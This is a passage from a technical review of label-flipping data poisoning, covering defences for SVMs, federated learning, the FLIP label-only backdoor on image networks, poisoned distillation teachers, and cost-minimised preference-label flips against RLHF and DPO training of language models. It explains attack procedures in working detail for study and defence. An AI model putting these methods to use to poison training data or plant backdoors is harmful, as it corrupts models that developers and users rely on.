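Voting works against scattered flips because false labels rarely form a majority among a point's neighbours. If a fifth of all labels are false at random and a point has nine neighbours, the chance that five or more of them have false labels is about 2 per cent. But an attacker can put the flips next to each other. Five false labels among the nine then outvote the four true ones, and the defence changes correct labels to false ones. Zhao and colleagues had observed that their flipped points formed clusters, and suggested that a defender who finds one flipped point should inspect the points around it. The greedy attack retrains the classifier without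 any relabelling, so it was not designed to get past a vote. Paudice and colleagues left coordinated flips to later research.

Bal and colleagues tested relabelling against several attacks in 2025, and some results fit this concern. In one test on the two interlocking crescents, they flipped the labels of the points furthest from a straight boundary, which tend to lie together in blocks. With 15 and 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the SVM trained on relabelled data had exactly the same error as the undefended one, as would happen if the vote confirmed the false labels. On images of the digits 1 and 7, with a quarter of the labels flipped by ALFA-tilt, relabelling raised the error from 28.7 to 47.4 per cent.

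Relabelling points by a vote of their neighbours can give clean points the wrong label, for example where two classes overlap or the boundary has fine detail. Paudice and colleagues expect these mistakes to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm. An even split is less likely when one class is rare, because the common class will win most of the votes where the two overlap.

Bal and colleagues found that error on the clean crescents rose from 3.2 to 11.9 per cent after relabelling, but only with one setting of the RBF kernel. With two other settings, error did not rise. Since the vote doesn't use the kernel, the increase is hard to attribute to relabelling alone.

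### The infinity-norm SVM

Other defenders leave the recorded labels as they are and change how the SVM uses them. The infinity-norm SVM of Demontis and colleagues minimises

$$\max_i |\alpha_i| \;+\; C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - z_i f(x_i)\bigr), \qquad f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) + b.$$

The first term is the largest weight of any training point. An $\alpha_i$ can be positive or negative here and is no longer tied to the point's label. Once one point has a large weight, the others can grow to the same size without further penalty, so the SVM tends to rely on many points. Training is a linear programme. The defender does not need to know how many labels are false.

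Demontis and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem about SVMs. Penalising a norm of the weights is equivalent to training against the worst small changes to the inputs, where a matching norm limits the size of those changes. Penalising the infinity norm corresponds to limiting the total change, which suits an attacker who alters a few values a lot. But the theorem covers changes to inputs, so applying it to flipped labels is an analogy. The analogy also assumes that the attacker can change only a few labels, while the experiments flip up to half of them.

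Besides a small artificial example, the experiments used six standard data sets, with labels flipped at random or by ALFA-tilt. The infinity-norm SVM and the least-squares SVM were the most robust, and both did best with a low $C$. On about 17,000 PDF files, some with malicious JavaScript, the infinity-norm SVM had the highest accuracy of the methods tested under ALFA-tilt. The paper shows these results only as curves.

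### FLORAL: training against simulated flips

Bal and colleagues instead expose the SVM to new label flips throughout its training. Their method, FLORAL, adapts adversarial training, in which a model trains on examples that a simulated attacker has altered to mislead it. Each round has three steps:

1. The simulated attacker lists the $2k$ training points with the largest weights $\alpha_i$.
2. The attacker flips the labels of $k$ of these, chosen at random. All other points keep their recorded labels.
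3. The SVM takes one small step towards the best weights for these labels, and then adjusts the weights so that they satisfy the usual constraints.

The number $k$ (unrelated to the number of neighbours above) ranged from 1 to 25 per cent of the training set. Training took 500 rounds on the crescents. Because the attacker always targets the points the SVM relies on most, the SVM cannot depend heavily on any of them for long. If the data were already poisoned, some simulated flips also restore true labels. On the crescents, they corrected 25 to 35 per cent of the false labels.

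The table gives errors at the end of training. "Influential" flips target large SVM weights on the digits and large gradients in a language model on the film reviews.

| Data | Labels flipped | Ordinary SVM | Neighbour relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | none | 3.2% | 11.9% | 3.4% |
| Two moons | 10%, ALFA | 10.7% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| Two moons | 25%, ALFA | 25.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
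| Two moons | 25%, ALFA-tilt | 27.8% | 20.9% | 17.6% |
| Two moons | 25%, greedy attack | 17.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | none | 0.8% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 10%, influential | 8.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 25%, ALFA-tilt | 28.7% | 47.4% | 21.2% |
| Film reviews | 40%, influential | 14.2% | 29.4% | 13.6% |

FLORAL is the more dependable of the two defences. It barely lowers accuracy on clean data and usually helps under attack, though sometimes only a little. Neighbour relabelling can do better, as it did against ALFA at 10 per cent, but it can also fail badly.

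Bal and colleagues present FLORAL as a large improvement on RoBERTa for film reviews, but nearly all the improvement came from using an SVM. RoBERTa, a language model they trained on the same tainted labels, had an error of 22.8 per cent. An ordinary SVM that used RoBERTa's internal representation of each review had an error of 14.2 per cent, and FLORAL's simulated attacks lowered that by about half a percentage point.

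A defender also has to choose $k$. Small values worked best on clean data and larger ones under heavy attack, so the right choice depends on how many labels are false, which the defender doesn't know. Bal and colleagues report the best-performing setting for the crescents, but they gave the rival defences a similar advantage by matching their parameters to the true share of flipped labels.

They also prove that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium between the SVM and the simulated attacker. The proof assumes a clear gap between the weights of the points the attacker flips and all others. Under a heavy attack, many points can have the maximum weight $C$, which leaves no gap between them. The proof also assumes that the attacker flips the top $k$ points, whereas the actual method includes a random choice. Convergence does not guarantee an accurate classifier.

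### Random flips and random forests

A defender facing careless annotators has an easier problem. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave randomly chosen training images a random wrong label. They used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of two collections with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost:

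| Data set | Labels flipped | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 2.4 | 2.75 | 0.55 |
| MNIST | 20% | 7.05 | 4.95 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 1.9 | 5.15 | 0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |

A random forest trains many decision trees on different random samples of the data and combines their votes. The forest here had 100 trees and never lost more than 0.75 points. Scattered errors mislead different trees in different ways, so they tend to cancel in the vote. The flips were also spread over nine wrong classes, so with a fifth of the labels false, each wrong class had only about 2 per cent of a digit's labels, while the true class still had 80 per cent.

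The differences in the forest's accuracy between flip rates are too small to mean much. Half a percentage point is ten test images, and Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed. On Fashion-MNIST, the forest lost less accuracy at a flip rate of 20 per cent than at 5 per cent, probably by chance.

We can conclude little about chosen flips from these results. An attacker who relabelled a group of similar 3s as 8s would mislead most of the trees in the same way, and their vote would no longer cancel the errors. The greedy attack needs only retraining and a validation set, so in principle it would work on a forest, although the forest's randomness would make small differences in loss hard to measure. Khan and Abusaqer did not try optimised flips, and Paudice and colleagues tested only a linear classifier.

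### Federated learning

In federated learning, many phones or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of these clients, which train it on their own data and send back updates. In the standard method, the server averages these updates. A malicious client controls all its own labels, but as Goldblum and colleagues point out, it has only a small part of the training data and does not know how the other clients' data are distributed. The fully informed attacker of 2011 is therefore an especially poor model of a malicious client.

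*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a targeted attack that needs no optimisation. Each malicious client relabels all its examples of one class as another, trains as usual, and submits the update. Over many rounds, the shared model may start to confuse the two classes while its overall accuracy stays high.

Averaging may dilute the effect. If 10 of 100 equally weighted clients are malicious and every client takes part, the malicious ones contribute a tenth of each average, and the other clients' correct labels counteract the flipped ones. How much this helps depends on which clients hold the relevant examples. If all 100 clients have the same number of images of the digit 3, a tenth of those images are mislabelled, but if the images are split equally among only 15 clients, including the 10 malicious ones, two thirds are mislabelled.

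The server never sees the data, so it cannot correct labels by majority vote among neighbouring points and can only look for suspicious updates. Some servers take the median of each model parameter instead of the average, or drop the highest and lowest values before averaging. Another method, Krum, keeps only the update closest to most of the others. These rules work best when honest clients have similar data. When their data differ a lot, the server may mistake an honest client with unusual data for an attacker or fail to detect a real one.

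Sameera and colleagues propose GShield, a defence that learns from early training rounds how much honest updates normally vary and later rejects those outside that range. They report that it raised accuracy on the attacked class by 43 to 65 per cent. Although they say it requires no prior knowledge of the attackers, it assumes that none are active in the early rounds. If a client flips labels from the start, GShield could learn to treat its updates as normal.

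Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) note in their review of federated learning, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, that MNIST is highly sensitive to clients with wrong labels, and that results on such simple images can be a poor guide to results on harder ones.

Privacy measures such as secure aggregation can prevent this kind of screening. Clients encrypt their updates so that the server learns only the combined result. Goldblum and colleagues observe that the server then cannot inspect individual updates for signs of tampering.

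## Deep networks and backdoors planted through labels alone

The optimised attacks on SVMs rely on a model that trains in seconds and always produces the same classifier from the same data. Deep networks take longer to train, and their results can vary between runs on the same data. They can also fit almost any set of labels, including false ones. Raising a network's error on all inputs is therefore hard, and attackers do better with a narrower goal, such as causing errors on one class or planting a backdoor.

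### Why ALFA does not carry over

Deep networks take much longer to train. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026), training a ResNet-32, a small image-recognition network, took about 56 minutes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes. At that speed, ALFA's five to ten rounds would take less than ten hours, which is feasible for an attacker. Correlated clusters would need more than 10,000 training runs, which would take over a year on one machine. The greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues would need about 665 million runs to choose 1,500 flips, because before each flip it tries all nine wrong labels on every remaining image.

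The mathematics of deep networks is a bigger obstacle to ALFA than the time it takes. An SVM's training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also a global one. A network's loss has many minima, and the random starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one training reaches. The attacker can work out how a set of flips affects one network, but the victim's training will produce a different one.

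ALFA-CR's shortcut also fails for deep networks, because it relies on equations that hold only for a fully trained SVM. Computing the exact gradient for a network requires backpropagating through every training step, which Jha and colleagues call computationally intractable. They first tried to approximate the network by its neural tangent kernel, which describes how a very wide network behaves during training. But the running time grew with the square of the number of classes, and they could apply the method only to problems with two classes.

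ALFA's objective also becomes much less useful. ALFA minimises $J(f_z, z) - J(f_y, z)$, so it favours tainted labels that the retrained classifier fits well. An SVM fits some sets of false labels much better than others, but a large network can fit even random labels. If it fits every $z$ almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero for any choice of labels, leaving aside the penalty on large weights. The attacker can then only make $J(f_y, z)$ large by flipping the labels that the original network is most confident about, which is little more than the furthest-first strategy. Even so, Chang and colleagues got some use out of ALFA's objective against neural networks on tabular data.

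A network that can fit individual false labels also doesn't have to misclassify as many of the inputs around them. In one comparison, Jha and colleagues relabelled up to 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 as a single class. Accuracy fell from about 92 per cent to 85 per cent with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, to 76 per cent with 20 per cent flipped, and to 57 per cent with 40 per cent flipped. Each drop in percentage points was smaller than the percentage of labels flipped. They chose these images because they resembled a backdoor trigger, so flips chosen to reduce accuracy might lower it further.

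### Flips aimed at one class

An attacker who only wants trucks to be classified as cars can change the labels of trucks alone. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested this on a network that identifies vehicles by their sound. The data were about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, 84 per cent of them cars and 2.7 per cent trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 randomly chosen truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5 per cent of all the labels. The trained network classified 95.7 per cent of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6 per cent, the same as without the attack.

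Dahme explains the unchanged accuracy with a simple bound. If trucks make up a share $\beta$ of the test set, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \beta \cdot (\text{accuracy on trucks}) + (1-\beta) \cdot (\text{accuracy on the rest}).$$

Even if accuracy on trucks falls from 100 per cent to zero, overall accuracy drops by only $\beta$, here 2.7 percentage points. The drop is smaller for rarer classes. Dahme states that the bound holds for any architecture and any attack, but it holds only if the flips cause no errors in other classes.

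On CIFAR-10, where the relabelled class was larger, the drop in accuracy was again close to that class's share of the data. Trucks make up a tenth of the training images, and when Jha and colleagues relabelled all 5,000 of them as deer, accuracy fell by 9.4 points.

The experiment is harder to believe than the bound. If the clean network recognised trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points, but accuracy didn't change. The training set held about 182 trucks, so Dahme flipped only a quarter of them. In CIFAR-10, relabelling a random 30 per cent of the trucks as deer led the network to classify only 23 per cent of test trucks as deer, even with a trigger added. Dahme also found no increase in success with 96 or 192 flips, although the training set contained fewer than 192 trucks.

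Dahme reports that the clean network mistook about 0 per cent of trucks for cars, which leaves the result unexplained. The result would make sense if the clean network had called most trucks cars, since a network that always answers "car" would score 84 per cent on these data, not far below 87.6.

A defender can catch such an attack by measuring accuracy separately for each class, if the test labels are trustworthy. A backdoor is harder to catch this way because the test set doesn't contain the trigger.

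### FLIP, a backdoor made only of labels

Backdoor attacks usually require the attacker to add a trigger to training images. *Clean-image Backdoor*, a 2023 paper, describes an attack that avoids this step for models that give each photograph several labels, such as "car" and "pedestrian". The trigger is a particular combination of objects, so the attacker can find photographs that already contain it and change only their labels. With one label per image, the method reduces to relabelling random images of one class.

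Jha and colleagues presented FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), a method for arbitrary triggers, at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. In their main example, the attacker wants the victim's network to classify trucks as deer whenever a faint pattern of stripes covers the image. No training image has the stripes. The attack has three steps.

The attacker copies every truck image, adds the stripes to the copies, labels them as deer and adds them to the training set. A network trained on this set, called an expert, has an ordinary backdoor. The attacker can't give the victim this network or the striped images, but can record how the network's weights change during training. Jha and colleagues trained 50 experts for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and saved the weights about four times per epoch.

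**Optimise soft labels.** Each clean image now gets a soft label, a list of probabilities over the ten classes, which the attacker computes from ten adjustable scores $\ell_{i,c}$. The attacker picks a saved set of weights $\theta_k$ at random and takes two separate training steps from it. One uses a batch of the expert's data, striped images included, and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same batch with the stripes removed and the soft labels in place of the originals, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker then adjusts the scores to reduce

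$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2},$$

the squared distance between the two results relative to the length of the expert's step. If this were zero at every step, a student trained on clean images with the soft labels would follow the expert exactly and end up with the same backdoor. In practice the match is imperfect and the two drift apart.

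**Round to hard labels.** A crowd worker has to name a single class, so the attacker scores each image by

$$s_i = \max_{c \neq y_i} \ell_{i,c} - \ell_{i,y_i},$$

the gap between the best wrong class and the true one. If a truck has scores of 2.9 for deer, 0.3 for horse and 1.2 for truck, then $s_i = 1.7$. The attacker flips the $L$ images with the highest $s_i$, each to its own best wrong class.

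The middle step avoids the bilevel problem. The attacker only has to work out how the labels affect one step of the victim's training, not where the whole run will end, and can easily compute that gradient.

The next table compares FLIP with relabelling random trucks as deer, for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. Success is the share of striped test trucks that the network classifies as deer.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, FLIP | Success, FLIP | Accuracy, random trucks | Success, random trucks |
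|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.38% | 0.1% | 92.38% | 0.1% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.09% | 54.9% | – | – |
| 500 (1%) | 91.73% | 87.2% | 91.71% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.68% | 99.4% | 90.95% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.87% | 99.8% | 90.04% | 23.0% |
| 5,000 (10%) | – | – | 82.97% | 94.9% |

FLIP and random flipping lower accuracy by nearly the same amount for the same number of flips, but FLIP succeeds far more often. Dey and Islam repeated the attack with 1,500 flips and got 99.7 per cent success, with accuracy falling by about three points. Random flips match FLIP's success rate only when no correctly labelled trucks are left, and by then the network presumably classifies trucks as deer with or without the stripes.

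Checking accuracy class by class may still reveal FLIP. If most of the added errors are on trucks, which make up a tenth of the test set, accuracy on trucks drops by about 25 points.

A network can learn to react to stripes from images without stripes, probably because each relabelled truck pushes the weights partly towards "stripes mean deer" and partly in other directions. The optimisation searches for a combination of trucks in which the other directions largely cancel. Resemblance to the pattern alone doesn't explain the selection, because picking the images that looked most like it worked little better than picking at random. The optimisation also needs experts that have had some training. With experts that had random weights, 1,500 flips gave only 22 per cent success, but a single epoch of training raised this to 87 per cent.

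### What the FLIP attacker needs to know

The attack takes little computation. Jha and colleagues still reached 99.5 per cent success with one expert instead of 50. They estimate that producing one expert and one set of labels takes just under an hour on a single graphics processor.

The attack can also work when the attacker is wrong about the victim's network. Labels computed with a ResNet-32 gave 98 per cent success against a ResNet-18, which has over 20 times as many parameters, while labels computed with a ResNet-18 gave only 82 per cent. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that simple surrogates can work well against more complex SVMs. But a large enough mismatch weakens the attack. Success fell to 40 per cent when the victim retrained only the last layer of a large network pretrained on ImageNet.

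The attacker's knowledge of the training data matters more. An attacker who saw 60 per cent of the training images reached 92 per cent success with 1,500 flips, compared with 74 per cent for one who saw 40 per cent and 22 per cent for one who saw 20 per cent. A single crowd worker sees only a small part of a large dataset and would therefore have trouble using FLIP, but a labelling company would not.

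The trigger matters too. With a pattern that changes just three pixels, 1,500 flips gave only about 30 per cent success.

### Soft labels from a poisoned teacher

Researchers had considered knowledge distillation a defence against backdoors, since the student network trains only on clean images. It works against ordinary backdoors. When Jha and colleagues trained a teacher whose backdoor succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, the backdoor succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time in the student, because the student was never trained on the teacher's outputs for triggered images.

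An attacker who controls the teacher's outputs can skip FLIP's rounding step and send the soft labels directly, which Jha and colleagues call softFLIP. To make the labels less conspicuous, the attacker mixes each one with the true label, giving the true label a weight of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time against a ResNet-18 student, which lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the success rate fell to 34 per cent.

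At $\alpha = 0.8$, every label still gives the true class a probability of at least 80 per cent. A developer who checked only the teacher's top answer for each image would find no mistakes. The attack uses far more than 1,500 labels, since it can alter the probabilities for every training image, but this takes a malicious teacher no extra effort.

### Auditing the labels

Jha and colleagues tested three existing defences against FLIP, all of which train a network on the tainted data and search its features, the numbers it uses internally to represent each image. Two did little to stop the attack. The third, SPECTRE, estimates how features normally vary within each class, using a method that a few bad examples cannot easily distort, and deletes the examples that stand out. It cut the attack's success rate with 1,500 flipped labels to 1.7 per cent, and the researchers recommend it.

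Dey and Islam asked whether a network trained on the false labels is the right place to look. They scored each label by the share of the image's 20 nearest neighbours that carry a different one, much like the vote that Paudice and colleagues used to correct labels. Then they kept the score fixed and changed only the features that determine which images count as neighbours. They measured the result by AUROC, the chance that a random false label looks more suspicious than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a backdoor that turns dogs into cats, they got:

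| Features used to find neighbours | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the tainted labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network trained on images without labels | 0.967 |
| ResNet-32 trained on the true labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control rather than a usable defence, because a defender who had the true labels would not need to detect the false ones. It shows that a ResNet-32 can produce excellent features for this purpose. The features fail only when the network has learnt the false labels, because learning them means moving the features of the mislabelled dogs in among those of the cats.

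For their main audit, Dey and Islam compare each image's DINOv2 features with the average features of every class. They delete images that resemble another class's average more than that of their recorded class, then train a new network on the rest. With trucks and deer, this removed 6 per cent of the training set and cut attack success from 99.7 to 0.2 per cent, with an accuracy of 92.2 per cent. SPECTRE cut attack success to 1.0 per cent and raised accuracy to 90.9 per cent, but only by deleting 20 per cent of every class. It has to delete so much because the defender doesn't know which class holds the false labels, or how many there are.

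The audit did less well on more similar classes:

| Attack | Images that could pass | Success, no defence | Success, SPECTRE | Success, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck to deer | 0 | 99.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| car to truck | 72 | 99.4% | – | 24.6% |
| cat to dog | 82 | 94.4% | – | 24.4% |
| dog to cat | 265 | 94.7% | 51.3% | 24.3% |

The second column counts the images in the original class that have at least half their neighbours in the target class, so that a false label on them would look normal. No trucks meet this condition when the target is deer, but 265 dogs do when the target is cats. Where such images exist, about a quarter of the attack survives, whether there are 72 of them or 265. Some of what survives is ordinary misclassification, since even a network trained on true labels classifies 6 per cent of the triggered dogs as cats. A defender might be able to use the count to predict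 whether the audit will work, but Dey and Islam tested only one of the 29 CIFAR-10 pairs with a count of zero.

A good detection score doesn't guarantee a safe network. On the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the audit (0.959 against 0.951). But when both methods deleted the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67 per cent of the time after Confident Learning and 26 per cent after the audit. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, whereas the defender deletes only the most suspicious few per cent of images.

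An attacker who knows about the audit can pick flips that look normal to it. In the dog-to-cat case, the audit then found only 1.4 per cent of the flips, while the simpler neighbour score found 58.5 per cent of them. But hiding the flips also weakens the backdoor. These attacks succeeded 14 to 24 per cent of the time after the defender deleted 5 per cent of the data, and only 4 or 5 percentage points more often without any deletion. The attacker didn't retrain the experts to take the audit into account, so a more thorough attacker could probably do more damage.

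The audit also depends on DINOv2 already handling this kind of image well. DINOv2 can classify CIFAR-10 images with 96 per cent accuracy just by comparing neighbours. Its features may be much less useful on medical scans or satellite pictures, which Dey and Islam did not test.

### A trigger that failed in the rerun

One of Dey and Islam's reruns, with a small black-and-white patch as the trigger, achieved only 32.4 per cent success from 1,500 flips, whereas Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images was almost identical, at 89.94 and 89.91 per cent, so the training seems to have gone as intended.

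Dey and Islam attribute the gap to the trigger. They put the patch in one corner of the image, whereas the published result used all four. Jha and colleagues had chosen four corners so that the patch would survive the random cropping of images during training. If the attacker computed the labels for four patches, a test image with one patch contains only a quarter of the trigger, so the network should react only weakly. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take a rerun with four patches. Dey and Islam ran the one-corner version once and draw no conclusions about defences from it.

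### Flipped labels in a model's context

Tabular foundation models don't need to train on the user's data. The user supplies labelled rows as context, along with the rows to classify, and the model predicts the missing labels. An attacker who flips labels in the context therefore affects the predictions immediately.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on detecting network intrusions. The context had 2,000 rows, half of them attacks, and they relabelled some of the attacks as harmless traffic. On the data set CIC-IDS2017, the accuracy was:

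| Labels flipped | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 98.9% | 88.2% |

TabICL's result at 20 per cent varied a lot between the five runs (standard deviation 7 points). If the percentages refer to the whole context, as they do for the backdoor in the same paper, then 400 of the 1,000 attacks had a false label at 20 per cent. Both models tolerate this surprisingly well, although the task is easy and nobody optimised the choice of flips.

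The backdoor needed far fewer rows, but it also changed their features. Nassiri and colleagues set some features of ten rows to an extreme value and labelled those rows harmless. Attacks with the same values then passed as harmless 96 per cent of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7 per cent with TabICL. FLIP shows that a trained network can acquire a backdoor from labels alone, but it works by matching training steps, which has no direct equivalent in a model that doesn't train on the context.

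### Swapped preferences in language-model training

Developers of language models often collect preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer an annotator preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. In both cases, a malicious annotator can flip a label by choosing the worse answer.

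*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calculates how few flips an attacker needs to produce a given reward model. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features of the answer. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with one column for each of the $n$ pairs of answers, holding the difference between the two answers' features, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the label favours the first answer and 0 otherwise. The training loss then depends on the labels only through the $d$ numbers in the product $\Phi t$.

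So if an existing attack changes the labels by $\delta$, any other change $\zeta$ with the same effect on those $d$ numbers gives the same reward model. The attacker looks for the cheapest one:

$$\min_{\zeta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\zeta_i| \qquad \text{with} \quad \Phi \zeta = \Phi \delta \quad \text{and} \quad 0 \le t_i + \zeta_i \le 1.$$

This is a linear programme, like the one in ALFA. Its solution can contain fractions, so the attacker has to round it, and the result is only approximately the same. With many more pairs than features, the attacker has many changes to choose from and the reduction can be large.

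There is also a limit to the saving. Write $v$ for the part of $\delta$ that affects training, which is its projection onto the rows of $\Phi$. Every suitable $\zeta$ has the same projection, so $\lVert v \rVert^2 = \sum_i v_i \zeta_i$, and this sum is at most $\max_i |v_i|$ times the cost. The cost is therefore at least

$$\frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\max_i |v_i|}.$$

Kusaka and colleagues tried the method on an attack that flips 5 per cent of the labels to make a model's answers longer. They trained whole language models with DPO, so the features could change during training, whereas the theory assumes they are fixed. On a set of about 74,000 pairs, the method cut the number of flips by 8 to 13 per cent. On a set of about 161,000, it cut them by 20 to 30 per cent but also weakened the attack. For the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, answers became 27 per cent longer instead of 55 per cent. On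 a set of fewer than 4,000 pairs, where the models had more features than training pairs, the method did not reduce the number of flips.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, found a similar simplification for DPO. They assume a log-linear model, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalising constant. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $o_i = \pm 1$ for the label of pair $i$, $\Delta\psi_i$ for the difference between its answers' features, and $\beta$ for DPO's temperature setting (unrelated to the share of trucks above). Flipping the label changes the gradient of the training loss by

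$$v_i = o_i\, \beta\, \Delta\psi_i.$$

This vector doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the attacker can compute the effect of every flip once and add them up, without retraining. To make training end at chosen weights $\theta^\dagger$, the attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to $-g^\dagger$, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at $\theta^\dagger$. The loss with the flipped labels then has zero gradient at $\theta^\dagger$. A penalty on changes to the weights makes this loss strictly convex, so $\theta^\dagger$ is its only minimum.

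Finding the smallest such set is still NP-hard. But no $v_i$ is longer than $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert / (2\beta)$ flips. The attacker may need more if the vectors point in unhelpful directions, and for some targets no set of flips works.

Yang and colleagues propose two search methods, one based on lattice reduction and a much faster greedy one. On 50 real preference pairs, both recovered all seven flips of a planted attack. However, the researchers had picked the seven flips first and computed the target from them, so they knew a solution existed. The test shows that the methods can find a small attack when one exists, but not how often a few flips are enough to reach a target that an attacker chooses.

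Both papers get their results by assuming fixed features, which makes the training problem convex, as it was for the SVM. When the features change during training, the effect of a flip on the gradient generally depends on the current weights, so the attacker can no longer add up the effects in advance.

Most defences for already collected preference data assume that labelling mistakes are random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) instead proposes versions of DPO designed to resist an adversary who chooses which labels to flip within a fixed budget.

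## The first attacks on graph-based learning, 2019 to 2022

Predictions for thousands of nodes in a graph can depend on a few dozen labels. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) uses training labels for 140 of the 2,810 nodes in Cora-ML and 60 of the 19,717 in PubMed, both citation graphs. An attacker who can flip 5 per cent of these labels changes seven on Cora-ML and three on PubMed. The flips are also hard to spot, because checking the subject of a paper takes more work than seeing that a picture of a truck does not show a deer.

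Between 2019 and 2022, three groups published label-flipping attacks on graph-based models. All three attacks replace the victim model with a surrogate whose predictions are a fixed linear function of the known labels, so the attacker can test a set of flips without retraining. The groups reported large losses of accuracy, although Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, later found flaws in how earlier studies had measured these losses.

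### Label propagation

The simplest of these surrogates is label propagation, a method from 2002 that classifies nodes without a neural network. It assumes that linked nodes usually belong to the same class. Write $S_{ij}$ for the strength of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$. Each labelled node has a score equal to its label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the method chooses the other scores $s_i$ to minimise

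$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)^2.$$

At the minimum, the score of every unlabelled node is the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. In matrix form, the solution is

$$s_u = (D_{uu} - S_{uu})^{-1} S_{ul}\, z = M z,$$

where $u$ stands for the unlabelled nodes and $l$ for the labelled ones, $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each node's total link strength, and $z$ holds the recorded labels. The sign of each score gives the predicted class. The matrix $M$ depends on the graph but not on the labels.

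A graph of six nodes is small enough to solve by hand. Nodes A, B and C have labels, and P, Q and R do not. The links are A–P, A–Q, P–Q, Q–R, R–B and R–C, all of strength 1. Using each letter for its node's score, the averages are

$$P = \frac{A + Q}{2}, \qquad Q = \frac{A + P + R}{3}, \qquad R = \frac{Q + B + C}{3},$$

and solving these equations gives

$$P = \frac{11A + B + C}{13}, \qquad Q = \frac{9A + 2B + 2C}{13}, \qquad R = \frac{3A + 5B + 5C}{13}.$$

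Suppose that A and C have the label $+1$ and B has $-1$, and that P, Q and R all truly belong to the positive class. The scores are then:

| Labels | P | Q | R | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0 |
| A flipped | −0.85 | −0.69 | −0.23 | 3 |
| B flipped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C flipped | 0.69 | 0.38 | −0.54 | 1 |

Flipping A's label makes all three predictions wrong. R has no link to A, and A counts for less in R's prediction than B or C does. But B and C have opposite labels, so their effects cancel out and A's label determines R's predicted class too.

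Flipping the label $y_j$ changes the score of node $i$ by $-2M_{ij}y_j$, whatever other labels the attacker flips, so the effects of several flips on the scores are additive. But a prediction changes only when its score crosses zero, so the effects on the predictions are not additive.

### One framework for regression and classification, 2019

Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, presented what they call the first poisoning attacks on this kind of learning. Their data sets have no links of their own, so the learner builds a graph by computing $S_{ij} = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2)$, the RBF kernel, for every pair of points. The attacker then maximises

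$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert g(Mz) - h \rVert^2.$$

For classification, $g$ takes the sign of each score, and for regression, where labels are numbers such as house prices, it leaves the scores unchanged. The vector $h$ holds the true values for the unlabelled points or, if the attacker doesn't know them, the model's predictions before the attack. The framework also covers changes to the inputs, which alter $M$, and targeted attacks, which minimise the distance between the model's outputs and those the attacker wants.

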